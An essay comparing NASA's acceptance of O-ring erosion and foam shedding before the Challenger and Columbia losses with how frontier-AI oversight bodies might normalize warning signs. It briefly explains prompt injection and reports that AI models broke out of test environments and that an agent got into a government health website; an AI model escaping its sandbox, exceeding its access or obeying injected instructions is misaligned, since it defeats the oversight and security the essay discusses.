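# Normalization of deviance: what NASA's shuttle losses suggest about bodies that oversee AI

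## The shuttle losses and the bodies that oversee AI

In the sociology of organizations, normalization of deviance is the process by which an organization comes to accept a condition that departs from its own earlier expectations. The people involved generally follow the organization's procedures, and each time the condition does no visible harm, it becomes easier to accept again.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of NASA and the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of thirty-three studies that found the same process in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. Governments and technology companies are now setting up bodies to oversee the most powerful AI systems, and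 the shuttle losses raise the question of whether such a body could come to accept the warning signs it exists to catch.

### The shuttle and its reviews

The Space Shuttle was a partly reusable spacecraft that NASA flew from 1981 to 2011. A winged orbiter carried the crew, a large external tank held the liquid fuel for its engines, and two solid rocket boosters supplied most of the thrust for the first two minutes of flight. Private contractors built the parts, including Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters.

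NASA cleared each launch through a flight readiness review, a series of formal meetings at successively higher levels. Contractors certified their own components, managers at NASA's field centers questioned those certifications, and senior officials held the final review in the last weeks before the flight. Each level had to report open problems to the level above and explain why they did not prevent a launch. A problem could therefore reach senior officials either as an obstacle to launch or as a known risk that had already been explained. Vaughan's study is largely about how one problem came to be treated as a known risk instead of an obstacle.

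Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986 because a rubber O-ring sealing a joint in one of its boosters failed in cold weather and let hot gas escape. Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had fallen from the external tank during launch and damaged the left wing. Each accident killed all seven people on board.

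Vaughan found that NASA had a clear structure for making decisions and that its managers and engineers had followed it before the Challenger accident. As she recounts in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she had been looking for misconduct, because the federal commission's report had given her the impression that amoral, calculating managers knew the risks and flew anyway. Documents in the National Archives changed her mind. Seventeen years after Challenger, the board that investigated the loss of Columbia drew on her work and reached similar findings. At a NASA luncheon afterwards, a woman in tears told Vaughan she couldn't believe they had done this again.

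### Some AI vocabulary

In AI, a model is the trained program underneath a product such as ChatGPT, and a frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded in 2023, adopted a definition that covers models which "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" (Thurrott, *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, and Anthropic Launch New AI Safety Group*). The Australian government refers to "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", as quoted in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Piper Alderman. Both definitions depend on current capabilities, so a model that counts as frontier one year can drop out of the class the next, even though it hasn't changed and its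 risks may be as large as before.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Some evaluations are scored question sets, called benchmarks. In others, a model works on a simulated computer network, or specialists try to talk it past its safeguards. DualChem, which Scale AI developed in partnership with US government testers and released in October 2026, is a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* gives Scale's results for roughly thirty frontier models. The best reached about 67% accuracy, and the models usually answered even when they had recognized a question as possibly dangerous. Someone then has to judge whether such a result is alarming by comparing it with a standard, called the baseline, which may be a rule that predates the test or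 the way last year's models behaved.

A threshold is a commitment in advance to apply safeguards or halt if a model reaches a certain level of capability or risk. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, recently sent members of the US Congress a draft bill containing one. According to 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the bill would let the Commerce Department stop a developer from training or using a model where AI might cause more than $1 billion in losses, or kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. Thiokol's engineers also proposed a limit, advising against launching below 53°F, and the temperature at Challenger's lift-off was 36°F. But they proposed it only in the hours before the launch, and they did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers.

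The last term is the system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. It usually describes the evaluations, their results, and the developer's view of whether the model has crossed any threshold. It is much like the contractor's certification at the bottom of the flight readiness review, because in both the builder vouches for its own product.

### Who oversees advanced AI in late 2026

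Two government bodies do much of the official AI testing in the English-speaking world. The British government founded the UK AI Security Institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests frontier models, often before release, under agreements with the companies that make them. It can publish and advise, but it has no legal power to stop a release. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department. Formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred name for AI.

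CAISI is in poor shape. According to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, it has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent leader: one director lost the post within days of taking it in April, and the next resigned after a few months. It has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told AP reporters that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the center's findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the president might bring it prominence and money. The White House also finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*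 (2026). An outsider would need to see both the standard and the results to know whether the government's testers were growing more tolerant from one model to the next, and by the autumn of 2026 little of either was public.

Australia plans a more powerful body. On 10 November its government announced that it would legislate to make protections mandatory for frontier AI companies and propose a new regulator to enforce them, with technical expertise from the Australian AI Safety Institute. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and notify the government rapidly of incidents, or face "significant penalties". Piper Alderman notes that there is no draft legislation yet and that the government hasn't said which models it would cover. The same day, the government released recommendations from its review of an incident in which an OpenAI agent, a model that takes actions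 on computers by itself, got into an Australian government health website.

Independent evaluators are separate from both the government and the developers. METR, a research non-profit in California, is among the best known, and much of its work measures how long a task AI agents can finish without help. These evaluators have only the access that developers grant them. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for third-party evaluators to have permanent access so that they can verify safety measures. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes Amodei's proposal and that month's disclosures, in which Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that models had broken out of test environments.

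Most of the larger proposals borrow from older institutions. In July Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared what the heads of three leading companies wanted. Amodei favoured a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power from its first day to block a model's release. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, wanted a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded private organization that polices US brokers under federal supervision. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, looked to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

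In May 2023 Altman and two OpenAI colleagues proposed an inspectorate that could examine systems, require audits, and track computing power and energy use. His July 2026 version is a US-led forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards, using access to frontier models and markets as leverage. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported an October talk in which he laid out for OpenAI's staff three paths that the industry has discussed. By 龙's account, he leaned towards the inspectorate but conceded that it would require large-scale coordination between companies or governments, while OpenAI could not yield to its competitors.

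Another of the paths was a joint project, which Altman called the "Demis plan" after an idea that Hassabis put forward about ten years ago. The model is CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states, most of them European, run together. A joint project would in effect merge the leading AI companies, or pool their output, and supply new models to the countries that took part. It would come closer to NASA than any of the other proposals, because one organization would both build the models and judge whether they were safe. (Altman's remaining path, in which a single company pulls far enough ahead to deprive its rivals of computing power, has no overseer in it at all. He told the staff that it was obviously bad.)

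The proposal closest to taking effect comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). Nine days later The Information, a technology news site, published a fuller story based on unnamed people familiar with the plan. According to the summary in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the Authority's name is tentative and it would launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would cover pre-release tests, how companies report safety incidents, and the accreditation of independent auditors. Nobody has yet set out what the Authority could do to a company that ignored it.

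The version of the plan that Hassabis published in July had Washington's backing and a board with a majority of independent members, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, passing them could become a condition of entering the US market. Then a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, and the three companies went ahead without federal oversight. FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to The Information, the Authority would follow FINRA's design but would not answer to a government agency.

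*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), another Wallstreetcn report, describes a working group that also has not agreed on whether the Authority should run tests itself or how it would divide the work with the US government's center. Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. One person with experience of the Frontier Model Forum doubted that such a body would solve much, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new institution.

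### Who has applied the concept to AI

In a 2025 essay about insecure products, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's term to AI. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison, who had long worried about prompt injection, posted the essay's central passages that December in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025). In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email so that a model reads them and carries them out. Rehberger argues that companies connect language models to systems where their output can have serious consequences, even though the models don't follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker is involved. In his account, nothing bad happens most of the time, so the companies relax their guard or drop human checks, reasoning that "it worked last time". They end up mistaking the absence of a successful attack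 for good security.

Rehberger's case resembles NASA's, and in one respect it is worse. Unlike the cold weather that affected the shuttle's seals, an attacker searches for weak products and can choose when to strike, so a quiet year in software is poorer evidence of safety than a year of safe landings. Rehberger's evidence is thinner, though, because the passages that Willison quotes describe an industry in general terms, whereas Vaughan had one agency's own documents. Willison also uses "normalization of deviance" slightly differently from Vaughan. He explains it as organizations getting away with ignoring safety protocols, but Vaughan was struck by how faithfully people at NASA had followed theirs. The difference matters for overseers because it is easier to catch an inspector who breaks the rules than one who correctly applies a standard that has slipped.

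Barkett and colleagues examine the developers of frontier models rather than products, and believe they are the first to apply Vaughan's work to that field in a sustained way. They discuss outside oversight mainly as a check that has weakened, so applying normalization of deviance to the overseers themselves is an inference. The flight readiness review gives that inference some support, because its members were reviewers whose task was to find reasons not to fly. But they worked for the agency that owned the shuttle and wanted it to fly, whereas the UK AI Security Institute has no frontier models of its own to release.

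## How NASA came to accept O-ring damage before Challenger

Within days of the accident, President Reagan appointed a commission to investigate it, chaired by former secretary of state William Rogers. Its members included the astronaut Sally Ride and the physicist Richard Feynman. The commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) begins its account of the seal problem with the joint's design and a pressure test in 1977, more than three years before a shuttle first flew.

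### The joint and its two O-rings

Each booster was a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel. Thiokol made the segments in Utah and crews at Kennedy Space Center in Florida stacked them, so engineers called the connections between them field joints. At each joint, a tongue on one segment's rim (the tang) slid into a U-shaped slot on the next (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings, a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the booster in grooves and filled the gap between the metal faces. The primary ring sat nearer the burning fuel, and the secondary ring sat behind it as a backup. A layer of heat-resistant putty shielded both rings.

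Thiokol's engineers expected ignition pressure to push the putty towards the rings. The putty would compress the air in front of it, and the air would squeeze the primary ring into the gap. If the primary did not seal, the pressure would force the secondary ring into place. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rubber, so the design did not specify how much of a ring could safely burn away, and any erosion departed from the design.

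The company had borrowed much of the joint from the Air Force's Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever made, to save money and avoid new problems. But the Titan's insulation fitted tightly from one segment to the next, so its single ring rarely had to hold back the full pressure. The shuttle's rings had to hold it back because they had only putty in front of them. The shuttle's tang was also longer, to make room for the second ring, and it bent more easily.

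In a 1977 test, Thiokol filled a case with water under pressure to imitate a firing motor. Its engineers had calculated that the pressure would close the gap between tang and clevis, but the gap opened by as much as 0.052 inch. They called the effect joint rotation and did not think it would cause serious trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters for NASA, thought it could let the seal leak, and wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". His branch chief signed two more memos, which Ray had drafted, in 1978 and 1979. The Commission found no reply to them. Ray and Thiokol still disagreed about the size of the gap in 1985, when they agreed to settle it with a "referee" test. They had not finished the test when Challenger flew.

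### Erosion becomes an expected result, 1981 to 1984

NASA rated parts by what their failure would do. In November 1980 it rated the field joint 1R, meaning that failure could destroy the shuttle and that the joint had a backup (the R stood for redundancy). But according to the text beside the rating, nobody knew whether that backup, the secondary ring, would seal once the motor had reached about 40% of its maximum pressure.

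Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in flight on the second shuttle mission, STS-2, in November 1981. When engineers took the recovered boosters apart, they found that the gas had eroded the primary O-ring of one field joint by 0.053 inch, the deepest primary-ring erosion ever found in a field joint on a recovered booster. Marshall's staff did not log the damage in the system they used to track other anomalies, and nobody raised it at the headquarters review for the next flight.

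Further tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that the secondary ring stopped working once the joint had rotated, and on 17 December they changed the joint's rating from Criticality 1R to Criticality 1. It was now classed as a single point of failure that would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA's program rules required a subsystem of this kind to survive one failure, so the shuttle needed a waiver to keep flying. Michael Weeks, a senior headquarters official, signed it on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two other officials told the Commission's staff that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but Weeks denied this. He recalled that the boosters had seemed among the "least worrisome" parts of the program.

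Several managers still believed the joint had a backup after NASA changed its formal status. Glynn Lunney, who ran the shuttle program when the waiver was approved, testified that he had expected two working seals except where the parts' dimensions combined unfavorably. Documents at both Thiokol and Marshall still listed the joint as 1R long afterwards.

The tenth flight, 41-B, in February 1984, damaged the primary rings in two joints, a field joint and the joint between the booster's casing and its nozzle. This time Thiokol filed a problem report, and its engineers worked out a rationale for continuing to fly. They believed that jets of gas were coming through small holes in the putty. They calculated that a jet could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inch, and in the laboratory a ring with 0.095 inch missing still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch. Marshall recorded that the problem was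 "not a constraint to future launches". Headquarters approved the next flight, 41-C, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion", and ordered a review of how crews sealed the joints. Thiokol sent a plan in May 1984, and the final response came fifteen months later.

Meanwhile, a safety check was probably making the damage worse. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to test the seal. At low pressure the putty could hide a leaking ring, so NASA raised the pressure in the field joints, in steps, from 50 to 200 psi. The higher pressure blew more holes in the putty, which let hot gas through. Only one field-joint problem had turned up in the first nine flights, but after the change more than half the missions had one. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% at 50 psi to 56% at 100 and 88% at 200. Engineers at Thiokol and Marshall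 had suspected the connection by the spring of 1984. They kept the higher pressure because they reasonably wanted to be sure that the primary ring could seal, and they now expected erosion as a by-product of their own procedure.

### Cold, a burned backup ring and six waivers

Flight 51-C launched on 24 January 1985 with its joints at about 53°F, the coldest launch yet. Gas blew past the primary rings in two field joints, blackened the grease behind them and, for the first time, heated a secondary ring. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, thought this was much worse than earlier damage. On previous flights, a jet of gas had usually eroded a ring that had already sealed, but this time gas flowed around a ring before it sealed. He described a race between the gas eroding the ring and the ring closing the gap.

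Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, urgently asked for an account of every earlier case of O-ring damage before the next launch. In its reply, Thiokol mentioned temperature as a factor for the first time, warned that the next flight could show the same behaviour, and concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". The eighteen-page briefing for Marshall's own review mentioned the cold, but the single page sent to headquarters did not. That page described the risk as acceptable because the exposure was brief and the joint had a backup, although Marshall had ruled two years earlier that it could not count on the backup.

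The next surprise came from flight 51-B, launched on 29 April. When Thiokol opened one of its nozzle joints in June, the primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inch and had apparently never sealed, and gas had eroded the secondary ring by 0.032 inch. The supposed maximum for a primary ring was 0.090 inch, and Thiokol had since lowered its estimate to 0.070. Mulloy said the estimate had assumed that the ring would seal. Engineers blamed the weaker leak check on that joint, done at 100 psi, and NASA raised the pressure to 200 psi. At the hearings, Ride asked Mulloy whether the error in the nozzle joint analysis made the field joint analysis suspect too. He answered that the field joints had already had the stronger leak check.

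In July Mulloy imposed a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, this barred a launch until engineers had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. He told the Commission that a constraint required him to show, at each readiness review, that the latest damage was within "our experience base". This test was looser than the written rule, because a problem can be within experience and still be certain to recur. Nozzle rings eroded again on four of the six flights.

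Thiokol's laboratory had meanwhile measured how cold affected the rubber. Engineers squeezed a ring between two plates and drew the plates apart at roughly the rate the joint opened. At 100°F the ring kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact when they stopped the test after ten minutes. A booster joint had to seal within a fraction of a second. On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that if a field joint failed the way the nozzle joint had, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and that the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order".

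On 19 August Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every earlier case of erosion. They asked for faster work on a fix and advised that it was safe to keep flying in the meantime, with some conditions on leak checks and assembly. Thiokol set up a task force, which struggled. One of its members, Robert Ebeling, began a report on 1 October with the word "HELP!" and complained of delay "by every possible means". In December Marshall asked Thiokol to close out long-open problems, and Thiokol's Brian Russell gave seventeen reasons for closing this one, although nobody had fixed it. When Rogers asked him why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff at Marshall recorded the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger flew. Mulloy called the entry an error, but nobody discussed the constraint at Challenger's readiness reviews.

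### The call on the night before launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature in Florida would drop into the low twenties overnight. The Rogers Commission reconstructed what followed from participants' testimony. At 8:45 that evening, a telephone conference began between Thiokol in Utah, Marshall in Alabama and officials at Kennedy. Boisjoly argued that cold rubber would seal more slowly, comparing it to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. If the primary ring took too long to seal, the joint would have opened too far for the secondary ring to work. Lund then presented Thiokol's conclusion that the shuttle should not launch below 53°F.

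NASA officials objected to the evidence. Soot had passed a primary ring at 75°F on flight 61-A the previous October, so warm joints leaked too. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly could not, and said only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy complained that Thiokol wanted to create a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and witnesses remembered him asking whether they expected him to wait until April. Mulloy didn't deny using some of those words.

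Thiokol asked for five minutes in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, said that it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision, and when the call resumed Thiokol recommended a launch. Somebody at NASA asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. None of the officials above Marshall who could have stopped the launch knew of Thiokol's objections. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of them.

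The participants had the figures to make a much stronger case against launching. They had compared temperatures only for flights with ring damage, which showed no clear pattern. When the Commission included the flights without damage, it found damage on only three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. (These counts match the field-joint data; the nozzle joints were also damaged in warm weather.) The Commission's table lists Challenger's joint at 31°F.

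### The steps by which a warning sign became the baseline

Vaughan came to this record from research on corporate crime. She told Times Higher Education that she had planned a short paper on how an organization's structure can keep people from knowing things, but ended up spending a fellowship year at Oxford on about 5,000 pages of hearing transcripts. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* she describes five steps that recurred whenever the joint performed worse than expected: a signal of potential danger appears, officials formally acknowledge it, engineers review the evidence, officials formally accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. Readers can check two rounds of this sequence against the dates in the Commission's documents.

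| Step | After flight 41-B | After flight 51-C |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | February 1984: erosion of the primary rings in two joints | January 1985: gas past the primary rings in two field joints, heat on a secondary ring |
| Official acknowledgement | Thiokol files a problem report and Marshall tracks the problem | Mulloy orders a recap of all earlier cases |
| Review | Thiokol estimates 0.090 inch as the most a ring could lose and finds that a ring still seals with 0.095 inch gone | Thiokol finds that cold made the leak more likely and that the next flight could show the same behaviour |
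| Acceptance | Headquarters accepts the possibility of some erosion | Headquarters accepts the risk and cites its review of 41-C |
| Launch | 41-C, 6 April 1984 | 51-D, 12 April 1985 |

The acceptance after 51-C is the clearest evidence for Vaughan's account. The single page that headquarters saw justified the new risk by citing the readiness review for 41-C. Managers were now comparing the joint with the last damage they had accepted, rather than with its design, in which gas never reached the rings. They did this even though gas blowing past a ring was a different and more dangerous fault than a jet of gas scoring one. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk" in this way.

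Even the engineers who opposed Challenger's last launch reasoned from the same baseline. The minimum launch temperature they recommended, 53°F, was the temperature of flight 51-C, which had produced the blow-by that frightened Boisjoly. Because the shuttle had survived that flight, 53°F was the lowest temperature they could defend. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable continuing to fly under normal circumstances, "normal being within the data base we had".

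The sequence fits less well at the start. After STS-2, headquarters did not officially acknowledge the erosion or record any acceptance of it, because the erosion dropped out of the reporting altogether. NASA's formal reviews can explain how the organization came to accept erosion from 1984 on, but not why the deepest field-joint burn on record attracted so little attention in 1981.

### Feynman and the "safety factor of three"

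In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist and Commission member Richard Feynman criticized officials for using O-ring damage as a measure of safety. Before Challenger's flight, they had noted that erosion on flight 51-C reached about a third of the ring's radius, and that in an experiment a ring failed only when it was cut a full radius deep. They called this a safety factor of three.

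Engineers mean something else by "safety factor," which Feynman explained with the example of a bridge. Suppose a bridge has to carry a certain load without any beam cracking, and its builders use materials that could stand three times that load. The extra strength covers unforeseen loads and undetected flaws. If the ordinary load then cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, and the design has failed even though the bridge is still standing. The O-rings were not designed to erode, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong, and its depth on one flight was a poor guide to its depth on the next.

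Officials had a mathematical model to predict the depth of erosion, which Feynman also criticized. Its makers had chosen a formula suggested by data on a similar material, then adjusted other numbers until the result agreed with the erosion they had seen. The original data points lay up to a factor of two above and below the fitted curve, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would have been unremarkable even if everything else in the model was right. The strength of a jet also depended on holes in the putty that nobody could predict.

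Mulloy defended the margin at the hearings with different numbers. He said tests had shown a ring sealing with 0.125 inch gone, about two and a half times the worst burn in a field joint, 0.053 inch. A questioner pointed out that earlier reviews had relied on a predicted 0.090 inch against a tolerable 0.095, a margin of about 5%. Either way, the tests could show how much damage a ring could survive but not how much the next flight would do. The nozzle joint on 51-B had already lost 0.171 inch, more than either limit.

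Feynman found that NASA had loosened its standards for the shuttle's main engines in the same way. NASA had started with the FAA's rule that an engine is certified for a given time only after two samples have run for twice that time without failure. The FAA counts a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. When cracks appeared in some of the shuttle's blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made that time the limit, which abandoned the factor of two. It later argued that only a broken blade was a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman accepted that the cracks might grow slowly enough for inspections to catch them, but thought nobody knew this well enough to rely on it.

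Feynman compared flying with eroded seals to Russian roulette, where surviving one shot is little comfort about the next. A later section covers the statistics of how much a run of safe flights can prove.

### Vaughan's three causes

Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of Vaughan's book, describes her three interlocking explanations for why so many capable engineers accepted such poor reasoning.

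The first part is what Vaughan calls the production of culture in the work group, meaning the engineers and managers at Marshall and Thiokol who regularly dealt with the boosters. Deviance was normalized in this group as its members came to believe that putty caused the erosion, that erosion limited itself, and that the secondary ring would stop whatever got past the primary one. Each idea had some test support, and each successful review made it harder to reopen. By 1985 even Ray, who had called the design unacceptable in 1977, was arguing with Thiokol's engineers about the size of the gap while the shuttle kept flying.

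The wider culture of production came from outside the group. NASA had promised Congress and the White House a cheap and frequent shuttle, and was trying to reach twenty-four flights a year. Thiokol had won its contract in 1973 largely on its low price. Vaughan argues that people in such a setting do not experience schedule pressure as a temptation to do wrong. They take for granted that spaceflight carries known risks, that paperwork must be complete, and that an engineer who wants to stop a launch must bring numbers. Boisjoly's warning failed by those standards because he offered photographs and his judgement to people who wanted a calculation.

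She uses "structural secrecy" to mean that the division of labour and the hierarchy kept information from people who needed it, without anyone having to hide it. The shrinking of eighteen pages to one is an example. Another is the rule that let Marshall leave erosion out of the anomaly reports it sent to the program office, because erosion was by then expected and so no longer counted as an anomaly. John Young, the chief of the Astronaut Office, called the O-ring seal "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about".

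Vaughan also asks how the warnings looked before the accident, and finds that they were mixed, weak or routine. Signals were mixed when good news followed bad or bad news followed good. Inspectors found no further erosion on the four flights after STS-2, though they could not check one of them because its boosters sank. Weak signals were ambiguous. The cold before 51-C seemed to be a freak event, and Thiokol's briefing described it as the worst temperature change in Florida's history, which suggested that it would not soon happen again. Signals became routine through repetition. By late 1985 most flights brought back damaged seals, so the damage no longer stood out. The pattern is easier to see in hindsight than it was for the people who received these signals months apart, among reports on everything else that was wrong with the shuttle.

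### Did NASA's managers knowingly gamble?

Vaughan's most disputed claim is that people at NASA conformed to the rules. SuperSummary, a study guide, quotes her as describing the apparent violations as "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules". Waiving a safety rule, for example, was itself a formal procedure with forms and signatures. In the abstract of *Theorizing disaster* (2004), Vaughan says that her own mistakes led her to find mistakes in the documentary record and turned her study into a revisionist account.

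The Commission's record only partly supports the claim that people at NASA followed the rules. The claim is strongest for the engineering reviews, where people did what the procedures required, and weakest for reporting upwards. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the program office in Houston, but officials there apparently never heard about this one. Arnold Aldrich, who headed that office, testified that critical problems were supposed to come to him and through him to headquarters. Mulloy's defence was that no launch rule covered the temperature of the joint, so he needed no waiver, and that he and his colleagues had resolved a matter that belonged at their level. He probably believed this, but he decided for himself which rule applied and passed over the one that would have brought in somebody from outside Marshall.

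Others who were there blamed pressure. Boisjoly testified that he and his colleagues had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that a launch was unsafe, the opposite of the usual position in a readiness review. Lund gave a similar reason for changing his mind. Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, he said, but that night it was trying to prove that the motor would not work, which it could not do. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, kept arguing with Mulloy while his colleagues conferred. He told the NASA officials that he would not want to have to explain to a board of inquiry why they had flown outside the motor's qualified conditions. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, and against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer".

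Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in complex technologies, objected that Vaughan had explained the launch decision by culture instead of power. In his reading, the engineers opposed the launch on 27 January rather than sharing a mistaken belief with their managers, and people with authority over their jobs and their company's contract overrode them.

Vaughan's answer rests on her second cause. She acknowledges the pressure and the inequality between NASA and its contractor, but holds that they had most of their effect years earlier, when Congress, the White House and NASA's leaders set the budget and the schedule. By 1986, in her account, everyone at Marshall and Thiokol considered them normal, so nobody had to order anyone to take a risk. Testimony from Hardy and Mason gives her some support, though both men had reasons to say what they did. Hardy remembered the argument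 as much like those on many earlier flights, and Mason said that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him.

The evidence from before that night favours Vaughan. In August 1985, Marshall and Thiokol briefed headquarters on every case of erosion, which managers would have been very unlikely to do if they believed the joint was likely to fail and wanted to keep flying anyway. They also had little to gain from flying with a joint they expected to fail, since losing a crew would stop the shuttle for far longer than waiting for warmer weather. And Thiokol's engineers had themselves written many of the justifications for flying. NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, reports the Commission's charge that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. "Should have known" fits the years from 1981 to 1985 well, and it is compatible with an honest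 mistake.

Perrow's account explains the launch decision itself better than Vaughan's. Thiokol's engineers unanimously advised against launching, and its managers reversed that advice without the support of any engineer in the room, after NASA, their customer, expressed displeasure. But Vaughan's account, unlike Perrow's, explains why the engineers had so little to argue with by then. After four years of accepted erosion, they could not cite the damage itself as a reason to stop, and had to show that this launch would be worse than the ones that had already passed review. The same pattern appeared with foam before the loss of Columbia, when other people held many of the posts. The Columbia board agreed with Vaughan, but its agreement is not quite independent confirmation because, as she recounts in *NASA Revisited*, she joined its staff and wrote a chapter of its report.

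## Why it happened again with foam before Columbia

The insulating foam that destroyed Columbia came from a part of the external tank that had shed foam on at least six earlier flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives as much weight to how NASA had come to accept falling foam as to the hole the foam made. The thirteen investigators held more than 200 interviews and had NASA review its launch photographs.

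### From forbidden debris to routine repairs

The tank held liquid oxygen at −297°F and liquid hydrogen at −423°F. Without insulation, ice would have formed on its surface, broken off at launch and hit the orbiter. Lockheed Martin, which made the tank, therefore sprayed it with an inch or two of foam and shaped thicker pieces by hand around some fittings. One of these pieces, the left bipod ramp, covered part of the attachment between the tank and the front of the orbiter.

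The shuttle's original specifications allowed the tank to shed no debris from its critical zone, apart from material that normally wore away in the heat of ascent. This was because the tiles and panels that protected the orbiter on re-entry were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark some of them. The designers assumed that only tiny pieces would hit the tiles and panels, and required them to withstand an impact of 0.006 foot-pounds.

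No flight met those requirements. After the first one, in April 1981, technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles, and engineers said they would have had a hard time clearing Columbia to fly if they had known how much debris to expect. NASA had pictures of 79 of its first 113 missions, and they showed foam coming off on 65. On average, an orbiter came home with 143 dents in its tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across. The left bipod ramp lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about one in ten. NASA didn't notice two of those seven losses until the Board asked it to look again.

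The amount of shedding stayed fairly constant over the shuttle's life, but NASA's response to it changed.

| Flight | What happened | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | The left bipod ramp loses a 19-by-12-inch piece | Repairs the tiles and closes the problem without addressing the foam |
| STS-32R, January 1990 | The tank loses foam in five places, including part of the ramp | Pokes vent holes in the foam to release trapped gas |
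| STS-50, June 1992 | The ramp loses a 26-by-10-inch piece; one gouge is the largest area of tile damage so far | One office calls the damage an "accepted flight risk"; another says foam is not a safety issue |
| STS-56, April 1993 | Foam damages a large area of tile | Closes the problem as "within experience base" |
| STS-87, November 1997 | 308 hits, 109 of them larger than an inch | Tests fixes over nine flights, then closes the problem as an accepted risk |
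| STS-112, October 2002 | The ramp loses a 4-by-5-by-12-inch piece, which hits a booster | Asks for a study, due after the next launch |

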